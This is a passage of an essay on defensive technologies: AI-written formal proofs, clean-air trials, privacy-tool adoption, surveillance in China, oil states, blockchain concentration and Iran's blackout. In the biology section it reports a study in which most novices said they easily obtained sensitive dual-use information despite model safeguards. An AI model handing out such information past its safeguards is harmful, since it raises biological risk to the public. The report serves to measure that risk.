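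AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the steps. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a good deal since then.

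They can also handle some real programs. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean language, reported that Claude had rewritten the compression library zlib in Lean with little human help. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. But most of the world's billions of lines of older code have no specification to check them against.

In September 2026, Vitalik Buterin rejected the claim that AI hacking means doom for cybersecurity and cryptocurrency (Singh, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*), and argued that formal verification favors defenders. He could be right, because defenders who search for flaws must find nearly all of them to be safe, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model. A correct proof rules out a whole class of flaws at once, so better AI would not help an attacker find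 one in that class.

Experience with verified software supports this, within limits. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs in ordinary compilers. After about six years of computer time, they had found no errors in the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, though they did find some in the parts the proof didn't cover. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers and found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the code that connected the verified program to the rest of the machine, and some were in the specifications. A proof that an app uses elliptic curves correctly would also not help if AI has found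 a way to break the curves themselves.

Who writes the specification matters to citizens. A company could prove that its messaging app never loses a message without proving that the app never sends a copy to the police. Users would need to read the specification, or rely on someone who has, to know what the company has proved.

### Why d/acc includes disease

Buterin includes biology in d/acc partly because good defenses against disease would give governments less reason to impose curfews, border closures and contact-tracing apps, as many did during Covid.

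Suppose each person who catches a new virus would infect three others. To stop it from spreading, a country has to prevent two-thirds of infections. If cleaner air already prevents 40% of them, each person infects 1.8 others, and the country has to prevent only 44% of the rest. That might take masks and sick leave instead of a lockdown.

Filters and ultraviolet light also work without data on who is ill or where anyone has been. A contact-tracing app may protect people equally well, but it creates records that a government could later use for something else.

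### Trials of cleaner air

Engineers measure air cleaning in air changes per hour. If a classroom's ventilation replaces its air twice an hour and a filter removes as many germs as four more changes would, the total rises from two to six, and the number of germs floating in the room falls to about a third of what it was.

Ultraviolet light can do much more in a laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested far-UVC, a kind that kills germs but barely penetrates human skin, in a room-sized chamber with about three air changes per hour. The lamps added the equivalent of 184 more air changes per hour and reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4%.

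It is harder to establish whether ultraviolet lamps make people fall ill less often. In one of the earliest trials, William Wells and his colleagues fitted lamps in some classrooms of schools near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of non-immune children caught the disease in classrooms with lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. But later trials in schools in New York State and England found little or no benefit overall. A likely reason is that the children also met outside the classroom, for instance on the school bus.

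In Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs housed on the hospital roof. One group breathed the air only when the ward's ultraviolet lamps were on, and another only when they were off. About 9.5% of the first group became infected, compared with 35% of the second. This is strong evidence that the lamps can make shared air safer. However, the guinea pigs had no close contact with patients, so the experiment doesn't show how well the lamps protect people who do.

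Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in four care homes in South Australia. They put ultraviolet units in shared areas and compared sections with and without them over more than two years. Sections with the units had 9% fewer respiratory infections, but the plausible range ran from 23% fewer to 9% more, so the trial did not find a statistically significant effect on its main measure. A second analysis, of weekly cases, found a statistically significant reduction of about 12%. The units probably reduced infections modestly.

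At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers detected the Covid virus in the air of a ward on most days when air filters were off and on none of the days when they were on. A later study of wards for older patients at the same hospital found no clear reduction in the number who caught Covid there. In 2023, Brainard and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of air treatment and found no strong evidence that it protected people in real buildings.

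Clean air may still prevent infections despite these results. In the Australian homes, residents could catch a virus in their bedrooms or from a nurse leaning over them. If half of all infections happened in the shared areas and the units prevented 30% of those, total infections would fall by 15%, which a trial of four homes could easily miss. But the results give little support to the hope that filters and lamps alone would stop a pandemic. Much larger trials, covering most of the places where a group of people meet, would be worth their cost.

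### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

The defenses need to be better if AI makes dangerous viruses easier to create. Models now answer difficult biology questions very well, but growing a virus also takes manual skill, which people usually learn by practice.

The research group Active Site ran the largest controlled trial in a real laboratory of whether AI helps novices do biology work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

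The people with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the whole sequence, which is the result that matters most, so the trial could have missed even a large effect on it.

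AI helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, on problems that could take hours. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

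Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was still a barrier to amateurs in mid-2025. That barrier may be weaker now, because the models used in the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025, are far behind those of late 2026. A model that can watch through a camera and correct someone's technique might help with the hands-on work, which the older models could not. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from AI's help with planning.

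### Copying a patch and installing a filter

In software, one repair can protect every user. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws once, and each Firefox user who installed the update got all of the repairs for almost nothing. Air cleaning, by contrast, needs equipment in each space. Putting a $500 filter in each of four million classrooms would cost a country $2 billion, and it would also have to find people to install the filters and keep replacing the parts that clog. Offices, trains and care homes would need filters too.

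Attacks, however, are easy to copy in both fields. A criminal can use one working program against thousands of companies, and a virus makes its own copies. Defenders can distribute software updates just as quickly, if people install them, but they have to do most of the work of cleaning the air before an attack begins. If a government waited for a new virus to appear before ordering millions of filters, most would probably arrive after the first wave.

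Filters go out of date more slowly than browsers, because they trap new viruses as well as old ones, while a browser needs new repairs every month. A school can also buy a filter without anyone's permission, and the maker cannot switch it off remotely. Software updates are more convenient, but they give the company that sends them lasting access to its users' machines.

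## Experiments on whether people use protective tools

Unlike an air filter, which protects everyone in a room, a privacy tool usually protects only people who install it, use it correctly and keep using it. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how many people do all three.

### Sending an encrypted email

PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gave ordinary people strong encryption for email. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may have, and the recipient decrypts it with a private key that only the recipient holds. By 1997, PGP's icons and menus looked well designed by the standards of the time.

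*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether experienced email users could sign and encrypt their messages. Each of the 12 participants played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. The researchers posed as the colleagues and sent hints when something went wrong.

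Only a third of the participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them thought the program had encrypted it. Seven used only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the message. Another misunderstood the system so completely that he created new keys for his colleagues.

Twelve people is a very small sample, but the test was easier than real life in one important way because the participants knew they had to encrypt. Whitten and Tygar point out that security is normally a secondary goal at best for people sending email, and that they may give up on it if it is too annoying.

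Better design within the PGP system did not help much. In 2015 researchers asked ten pairs of people to exchange encrypted mail with Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool that works inside webmail, and nine pairs failed. BuzzFeed News reports that only one of those nine managed to exchange keys. One participant said they would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead.

Messaging apps later prevented most of these mistakes by creating and exchanging the keys automatically. But people may still not use an easy tool if they don't want what it offers.

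### Free access to blocked news

China blocks many foreign websites, including most large Western news outlets. People can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. In surveys from the 2010s, roughly 3–5% of respondents used VPNs regularly.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether cost and inconvenience keep people from using tools that bypass censorship. In 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, set aside 331 who already used such tools, and divided the rest at random. About 960 students received a free 18-month subscription to a fast service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. About two-thirds of these students were also encouraged, over four months, to read foreign news.

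Free access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Only 55% of the students offered the service activated it, while 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Students given access but no encouragement spent virtually no time on blocked news sites, though many used Google and YouTube.

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters describing foreign news sites, but the newsletters had little effect. The researchers then ran four quizzes that paid students $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Reading increased and stayed higher for the remaining year of the experiment, by an average of 3.4 minutes a week. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the newspaper's site.

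Chen and Yang doubt that fear was the main obstacle, since such small payments would hardly have overcome it. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, and most users visited pornographic sites anyway. The students seem to have underestimated how useful foreign news would be until they tried it. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the service. But nearly 21% of those given access but no encouragement intended to renew, so some of this demand was for search and entertainment.

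The news made the encouraged students more knowledgeable about censored events, less trusting of the government and more likely to want different institutions. More of them planned to attend graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to plan to protest. In Hirschman's terms, the information encouraged exit more than voice, so it gave the students little new power over the government.

The participants were elite students, and 24% of them dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. The experiment was also too small to provoke the government, which might have blocked the service if millions of people had started using it to read foreign news.

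### Pizza and the order of a list

Other experiments tested whether people who say they want privacy will accept a small inconvenience to get it. In 2014 a student project at MIT offered every undergraduate $100 in bitcoin, and about 3,100 accepted. Athey, Catalini and colleagues built experiments into the sign-up process and reported them in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first version 2017).

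The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a pizza to share with those friends. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends by giving false addresses. Students also chose a digital wallet from a randomly ordered list. The wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public, but a wallet's place on the list strongly influenced the choice, often against the student's stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption made the students who saw it less careful.

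The pizza result is easier to explain away, because a friend's email address is not very sensitive and a student could reasonably decide that sharing it would do no harm. Someone asked to name the members of a strike committee might behave differently. The effect of list order is more worrying, because moving a wallet from third place to first doesn't make it more private.

### When a habit is interrupted

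The Chinese government unintentionally created a much larger test when it suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) used public posts tagged with a location to compare behavior before and after the block.

The block cut the number of people in Hobbs and Roberts's sample who posted from the mainland each day from about 6,400 to 3,400. The 53% who kept posting could do so only with a VPN or similar tool. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the block.

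Many of the new VPN users had shown no interest in politics. They wanted to keep sharing photographs, but the VPN also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and the blocked pages of Wikipedia. Some began to follow Chinese activists and discuss the Hong Kong protests. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found a similar effect during the pandemic.

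The estimate of 8 to 16 million is rough because few users attach a location to their posts and the researchers had to guess how many do. The block was also not randomly assigned, but it is hard to think of another reason why VPN downloads would jump that day.

This result is compatible with the Beijing experiment because Instagram users had lost something they used every day, while the students were offered something they had never missed. A government that restricts information slowly, or supplies a good domestic substitute, can probably avoid the gateway effect. Similarly, if labor leverage declines over ten years, there may be no single day when millions of people notice a loss and look for protection.

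### Encryption without a choice

In 2016 WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for about a billion people, who only had to update the app. Its owner, Meta, said in 2025 that WhatsApp had more than three billion monthly users. Most of them have probably never made a decision about encryption.

Instagram, which Meta also owns, let users in some regions turn on encryption separately for each chat. Meta withdrew the feature after May 8, 2026, and Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs* quotes the company's explanation that "very few people" had opted in. Sifaoui (2026) argues in *Built to fail* that low use was the predictable result of hiding the feature and offering it only in some places. The experiments support her, so the low use is weak evidence that few people would have wanted encryption.

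Defaults have similar effects on cookie consent and on opt-outs from AI training. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied the banners that ask website visitors to accept tracking cookies. Putting an option behind extra clicks pushed people strongly toward the others, and many closed the banner without choosing. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) finds that between 15% and 78% of websites' opt-outs from AI training came from a default set by the company that supplied their software or hosting. Most website owners without such a default did nothing.

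Inertia only partly explains whether people use protective tools. In an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues, some shoppers received an untraceable $10 gift card and could exchange it for a $12 card that recorded their purchases. About half kept the private card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card, and only about one in ten gave up $2 for privacy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this difference to loss aversion, meaning that people dislike losing privacy they already have more than they value gaining it.

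Defaults matter even more for groups, because everyone in a conversation needs the tool. Suppose 20% of people have an encrypted app and installed it independently of one another. The chance that two people both have it is 4%, and the chance that all ten members of a strike committee have it is about one in ten million. If 90% of people have it, the committee's chance is 35%. The members could agree to install it together, but they would have to arrange that over a channel the employer might be able to read. Having a rare app can also make people look as if they have something to hide, while having WhatsApp reveals almost nothing about them.

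The weakness of a default is that somebody else controls it. The digital rights group EFF notes that Meta promised default encryption for both Messenger and Instagram but delivered it only on Messenger. Removing encryption is also much less noticeable than blocking a website. Photographs still load and messages still arrive, so most users can keep up their habits without doing anything.

### Privacy with AI assistants

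People now tell AI assistants things they might not tell a friend. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a US survey in which most respondents were unwilling to share their chatbot history, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The MIT experiment gives good reason to doubt that they would all refuse a real offer.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

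Zou also asked participants to choose between hypothetical subscriptions with different prices and privacy rules. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount they would pay to avoid human review rose to $15.24. Nobody had to pay, so the relative values are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. Zou works for a company, Profound.

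Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted more protective tools, such as temporary chats. Zou concludes that the main problem is a lack of information. That may be too hopeful, since people who already care about privacy are more likely to look up the policy. Athey and colleagues assigned information at random and found that telling students more about the trade-offs did not stop them from acting against their own preferences.

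How people learn about a risk seems to matter. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people did a simulated shopping task with real money. Participants could use an AI that improved their purchases but needed their data, which might leak to a seller who would then charge them more. In a neutral version, a random surcharge of the same size replaced the leak.

When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same as in the neutral version. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the share who used the AI was 56% in the neutral version, 42% when the leak would expose their preferences, and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. Many also bid more for a label guaranteeing safety than it could earn them. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), which reports another online experiment,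 likewise attributes people's apparently inconsistent choices to uncertainty about risk.

The demand for a trustworthy label is encouraging, but the label tested was always accurate. In the MIT experiment, even irrelevant reassurance made students less cautious, so a dishonest company could profit from the same demand. A secure enclave is better because the phone does the checking, and its owner doesn't have to read or understand anything.

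### Making private AI the default

Running an AI model at home today is more like using PGP in the 1990s than using WhatsApp, and even a skilled user like Hegghammer rarely does it. AI agents could do much of the installation, but the experiments suggest that most people would still not start running their own models.

Private AI would spread much faster if phones and computers came with a system like Apple's switched on. Cost need not be a serious obstacle. If an enclave added 5% to a $20 monthly subscription, the extra $1 would be far less than the $11.20 that Zou's participants seemed willing to pay to avoid human review.

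AI companies have stronger reasons to keep reading users' conversations than WhatsApp had. They can train on them, use them to select advertisements and search them for people planning cyberattacks. A law could require companies to make conversations private by default, but citizens are more likely to get such a law passed while their work is still needed.

A private default would also leave control with the company that set it. Tools that people run themselves are therefore worth maintaining even if few use them in ordinary times. On the day China blocked Instagram, four of the ten most downloaded free iPhone productivity apps there were VPNs. Millions of people could change their habits so quickly because developers had already built the tools.

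## Statistical studies of surveillance, protest and states that need few workers

The more surveillance strengthens rulers, the more people lose by leaving protective tools unused. Most of the statistical evidence on surveillance comes from China, where local governments adopted surveillance technology at different times, so researchers can compare places that had it with places that did not yet.

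### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

The police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

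It is hard to measure whether the technology works because the prefectures that buy the most are often those with the most protest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which the police can't control. When people are protesting somewhere in China, rain or thunder in other places affects whether people there join in. The researchers tested whether weather that favors unrest produced less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

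One standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. For example, if such weather normally brought eight extra protests, it would bring six in the first case and four in the second. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce it either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government.

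The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about half. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and a mayor who bought facial recognition may also have done other things to discourage protest. Beraja and colleagues checked one of these, police hiring, and it made little difference to the result. They don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, but their data end in 2020, and the technology has improved a great deal since.

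A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is early evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a ruler has to rely on. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Surveillance technology therefore has a paying customer that helps improve it, which many of the defensive technologies in Buterin's program lack.

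### Surveillance and welfare

Surveillance may also affect how well a government treats people it doesn't want to arrest. A dictator who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep the whole population fairly content, for instance by funding pensions and clinics. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

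Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the Golden Shield, a national police surveillance project. Its first phase linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. Xu compared how county spending changed in the two groups between 1994 and 2007. Counties with the finished system then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the method. In a related comparison, their security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county than the other counties' spending would predict. Their welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower than predicted, because it grew more slowly.

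The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu used a list of political prisoners for 2006 to 2017 and found that the cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13.

The prisoner result is more convincing than the spending result because the cameras arrived in several waves, and before they did, arrests had followed almost the same path in the third wave of pilot counties as in counties that never became pilots. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase. The 40 early prefectures had also won awards for completing that phase well, so their police may already have been better organized. The evidence on public services is mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected but no clear change in school enrollment. Their cotton harvest was 12% smaller.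 Xu counts this as a sign of weaker support for farmers, but these counties could also have been turning farmland into suburbs.

If Xu is right, privacy can protect people and also lead their government to provide for them, because a government that cannot identify its opponents has to keep everyone content. However, this works only while the government fears an uprising, and a ruler with loyal robots might not fear one, even if he could not identify his opponents.

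By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have imprisoned most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to show them how the system worked.

Later studies disagree about how long the effects last. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarizes a talk in which Xu drew on an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He concluded that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics and can spread quickly with little resistance because it is unintrusive. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that its effect on everyday obedience fades as people get used to it and revise their view of the risks. Both could be true, since someone who learns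 that a camera rarely leads to a fine for littering may still stay away from a protest.

### Why fewer protest movements succeed

If surveillance strengthens rulers, movements against them should be failing more often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government or win independence. Just over half relied mainly on nonviolent methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations. Chenoweth treats a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

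The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34%. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed in about 90% of cases since 2010. This is a narrower group, because a movement can remove a president without demanding democracy.

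Chenoweth accepts that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing uprisings, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence. In Chenoweth's view, the historical record gives little support to two other explanations: that today's regimes are more firmly entrenched, and that the United States puts less pressure on them to respect human rights. Chenoweth considers changes in the movements themselves most important. Campaigns' average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. More than half of campaigns now have a violent fringe, up from about a third. They also rely heavily on social media, which can bring out crowds within days but seldom builds an organization that can negotiate or plan, and which lets the police see who is involved.

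Movements have also come to favor demonstrations over general strikes, though Chenoweth thinks strikes do more to disrupt a regime. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports the same view of strikes and boycotts from Chenoweth's later work. Early in the Covid pandemic, warehouse workers, grocers and nurses often won masks and hazard pay quickly by walking out, because food supplies and hospitals depended on them. If strikes are the more powerful method, automation would take away the better of a movement's two main tools and leave it with demonstrations, which surveillance cameras can record more easily.

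These explanations are hard to separate. A movement might be small because its organizers planned badly or because cameras frightened people away, but the data include only how many people came. Encrypted messaging would help much more in the second case.

Part of the decline in success rates may come from better reporting. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. Small failed campaigns were probably the most likely to go unrecorded. If 30 of 60 known campaigns succeeded in an earlier decade, the recorded success rate would be 50%. If researchers had missed another 30 that failed, the true rate would be 33%, about the same as now.

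Researchers also dispute the older finding that made the data famous. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) concluded that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found that the book had misreported some results in ways that favored its argument, and that modest changes to the statistical models weakened others. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolence works substantially better, though they found no sign that it backfires.

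Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, which Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The argument is mostly about whether nonviolence works better than violence, so it does not settle whether both have become less effective. But it is a good reason not to rely heavily on precise percentages from a few hundred very different campaigns.

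### Oil wealth and democracy

Oil states are the closest historical parallel to a government that can pay for itself without its citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops and other commodities did not. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it can make a country rich without the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to produce democracy.

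Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether dependence on oil leads to dictatorship or dictatorship leads to dependence on oil. A dictator who drives out manufacturers, for example, may be left with little to export except oil. To avoid this problem, in a 2011 paper Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil or minerals hindered democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

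Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Oil made no clear difference until the 1970s, but since about 1980 it has strongly inhibited democracy. Countries that produced little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth per person. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high.

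Many of the countries that Haber and Menaldo counted as unharmed by oil had become more democratic, but countries without oil had done so faster. The gains therefore do not show that oil was harmless, because these countries might have democratized faster without it.

The timing fits a change in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Those countries' governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept terms better for the governments, mostly between 1973 and 1976. This suggests that oil does the most political harm when the government itself collects the income, as the theory of the intelligence curse would predict.

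The later study is stronger than Ross's first one because the effect appears even when each country is compared with its own past. It still can't rule out other changes that affected oil states at the same time, such as greater foreign protection for friendly monarchies. Latin America is one exception to the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. AI revenue might have the same effect if the government collected enough of it.

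### How far the comparison with AI holds

In one respect, the danger from AI is greater than the experience of oil states suggests, because these states still need people to pump, guard and administer the oil, as Drago and Laine recognize. AI would also take away people's wages, while most people in an oil state can still earn a living.

The oil data may overstate the danger in another respect. Andersen and Ross measured whether dictatorships become democracies, so their result is much weaker evidence on whether an established democracy would collapse once it had another source of income. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it still is. One country proves little, but Norway supports the view that institutions matter most if they exist before the money arrives. If so, people in today's democracies have a better chance of keeping them than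 the oil data suggest, provided their institutions can survive a much greater loss of leverage than Norwegians ever faced.

The small Gulf monarchies show that a state can keep providing for citizens who have little bargaining power. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens well-paid government jobs, free health care and other benefits, though they have little say in who rules them. Citizenship can therefore bring people income even when their work does not. Foreigners do most of the work and make up almost nine-tenths of the population. These countries could hardly function without them, yet a construction worker from Nepal has very little influence because his employer can send him home and hire someone else.

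This is only modestly reassuring. Qatar shares its gas income among a few hundred thousand citizens, and its rulers can withdraw benefits from any of them. A large country would have to divide its AI revenue among many more people, and whether its rulers did so would depend on loyalty, custom or law.

### Concentration in Bitcoin and Ethereum

Supporters of decentralization want people to depend on no single ruler or company, so it matters whether systems designed to be decentralized stay decentralized. Blockchains are unusually well suited to checking this because anyone can read their records. Bitcoin is a shared list of payments that grows by one block of payments about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete to add each block and earn a reward. A small miner might wait years for a reward, so most join a pool that combines their computing power and pays them steadily. The pool's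 operator usually decides which payments go into its blocks.

The Nakamoto coefficient, which Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed in 2017, is a common measure of concentration. It is the smallest number of parties that together could disrupt the system. Suppose five pools have 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% of Bitcoin's computing power. Reliably disrupting Bitcoin takes more than half, so the coefficient is three. If the coefficient is lower, fewer people have to conspire, or a government has to pressure fewer companies.

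Ethereum replaced mining with staking in 2022. Owners of its currency, ether, lock some of it up and take turns proposing and approving blocks. Anyone with more than a third of the stake can stop the network from making payments final, so the Nakamoto coefficient uses a lower threshold for Ethereum. Specialized companies called builders assemble most of the blocks, and the stakers usually accept whichever block pays them most.

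| Task | Two largest parties | Approximate combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining Bitcoin, spring 2025 | Foundry USA and AntPool | Just under half |
| Staking ether, early 2025 | Lido and Coinbase | A little over a third |
| Building Ethereum blocks, October 2024 | Beaverbuild and Titan | Over 80% |

Bitcoin's coefficient was three in spring 2025, and Ethereum's was two. Both are very low for systems with many thousands of participants. But these figures depend on who counts as a single party. Lido pools ether from many owners and divides it among more than 30 companies that run the computers. If each company counts separately, Ethereum's coefficient was at least three and probably higher, because Coinbase, the largest operator, had only about 11%.

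Bitcoin's figure may be too high for a similar reason. In 2025 the pseudonymous Bitcoin developer b10c reported that several smaller pools seemed to get the contents of their blocks from AntPool. Counting them with AntPool would lower the coefficient to two. The developer also estimated that six pools mined more than 95% of all blocks.

Concentration has both risen and fallen. One pool, GHash.io, briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power in June 2014. This caused alarm, and miners left. Mining was much less concentrated by 2017, but later became more concentrated again. Lido's share of all staked ether fell from almost a third in 2023 to about a quarter in 2025. Large pools have a lasting advantage because they offer steadier income, but a miner can switch to another pool within minutes. This gives miners some of the leverage that workers have over an employer, because a pool is worth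 almost nothing without their machines.

A system can also depend on a few parties in ways that market shares don't measure. In early 2024 roughly four-fifths of Ethereum's stakers used the same program, Geth, so a serious flaw in it could have affected all of them, however widely ownership of ether was spread. Most Bitcoin miners use machines from one Chinese company, Bitmain.

Even the table's highest figure would mean only a short delay for a refused payment. If two builders made 80% of Ethereum's blocks and both refused someone's payment, it would wait an average of five blocks, or about a minute, for a block from another builder. A majority of Bitcoin's miners could do much more harm, because they could also reject every block in which anyone else included the payment.

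## Cases of shutdowns, war damage and government orders

Market shares give a rough idea of how easily someone could shut a system down. Governments and armies have also tried to shut down satellite internet, power grids, encrypted backups, a cryptocurrency service and two of the most advanced AI models. These cases are too few to show how often protection fails, but they do suggest which parts tend to fail first.

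### Iran's blackout

Iranians began protesting against their government in late December 2025, and on the evening of January 8, 2026, the government cut them off from the internet. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* records that traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and was close to zero by about 10:15 p.m. The blackout lasted until January 25. A second began on March 1, soon after military operations reached the country, and lasted 86 days.

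The government could act so quickly because nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company. Networks constantly announce which addresses they can reach. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced during the blackouts, while the company's gateway discarded the data that arrived. In January the number of Iranian devices visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 to 19,000.

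Encrypted apps don't work when no data gets through. Many people in Iran had used VPNs in earlier blackouts, but a VPN needs some working connection to a computer abroad. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) notes that banking and local apps, which had kept working in the past, failed this time too. The government also cut domestic networks and phone service, according to *Total Blackout* (2026), a report by Filter.Watch, which monitors Iran's internet.

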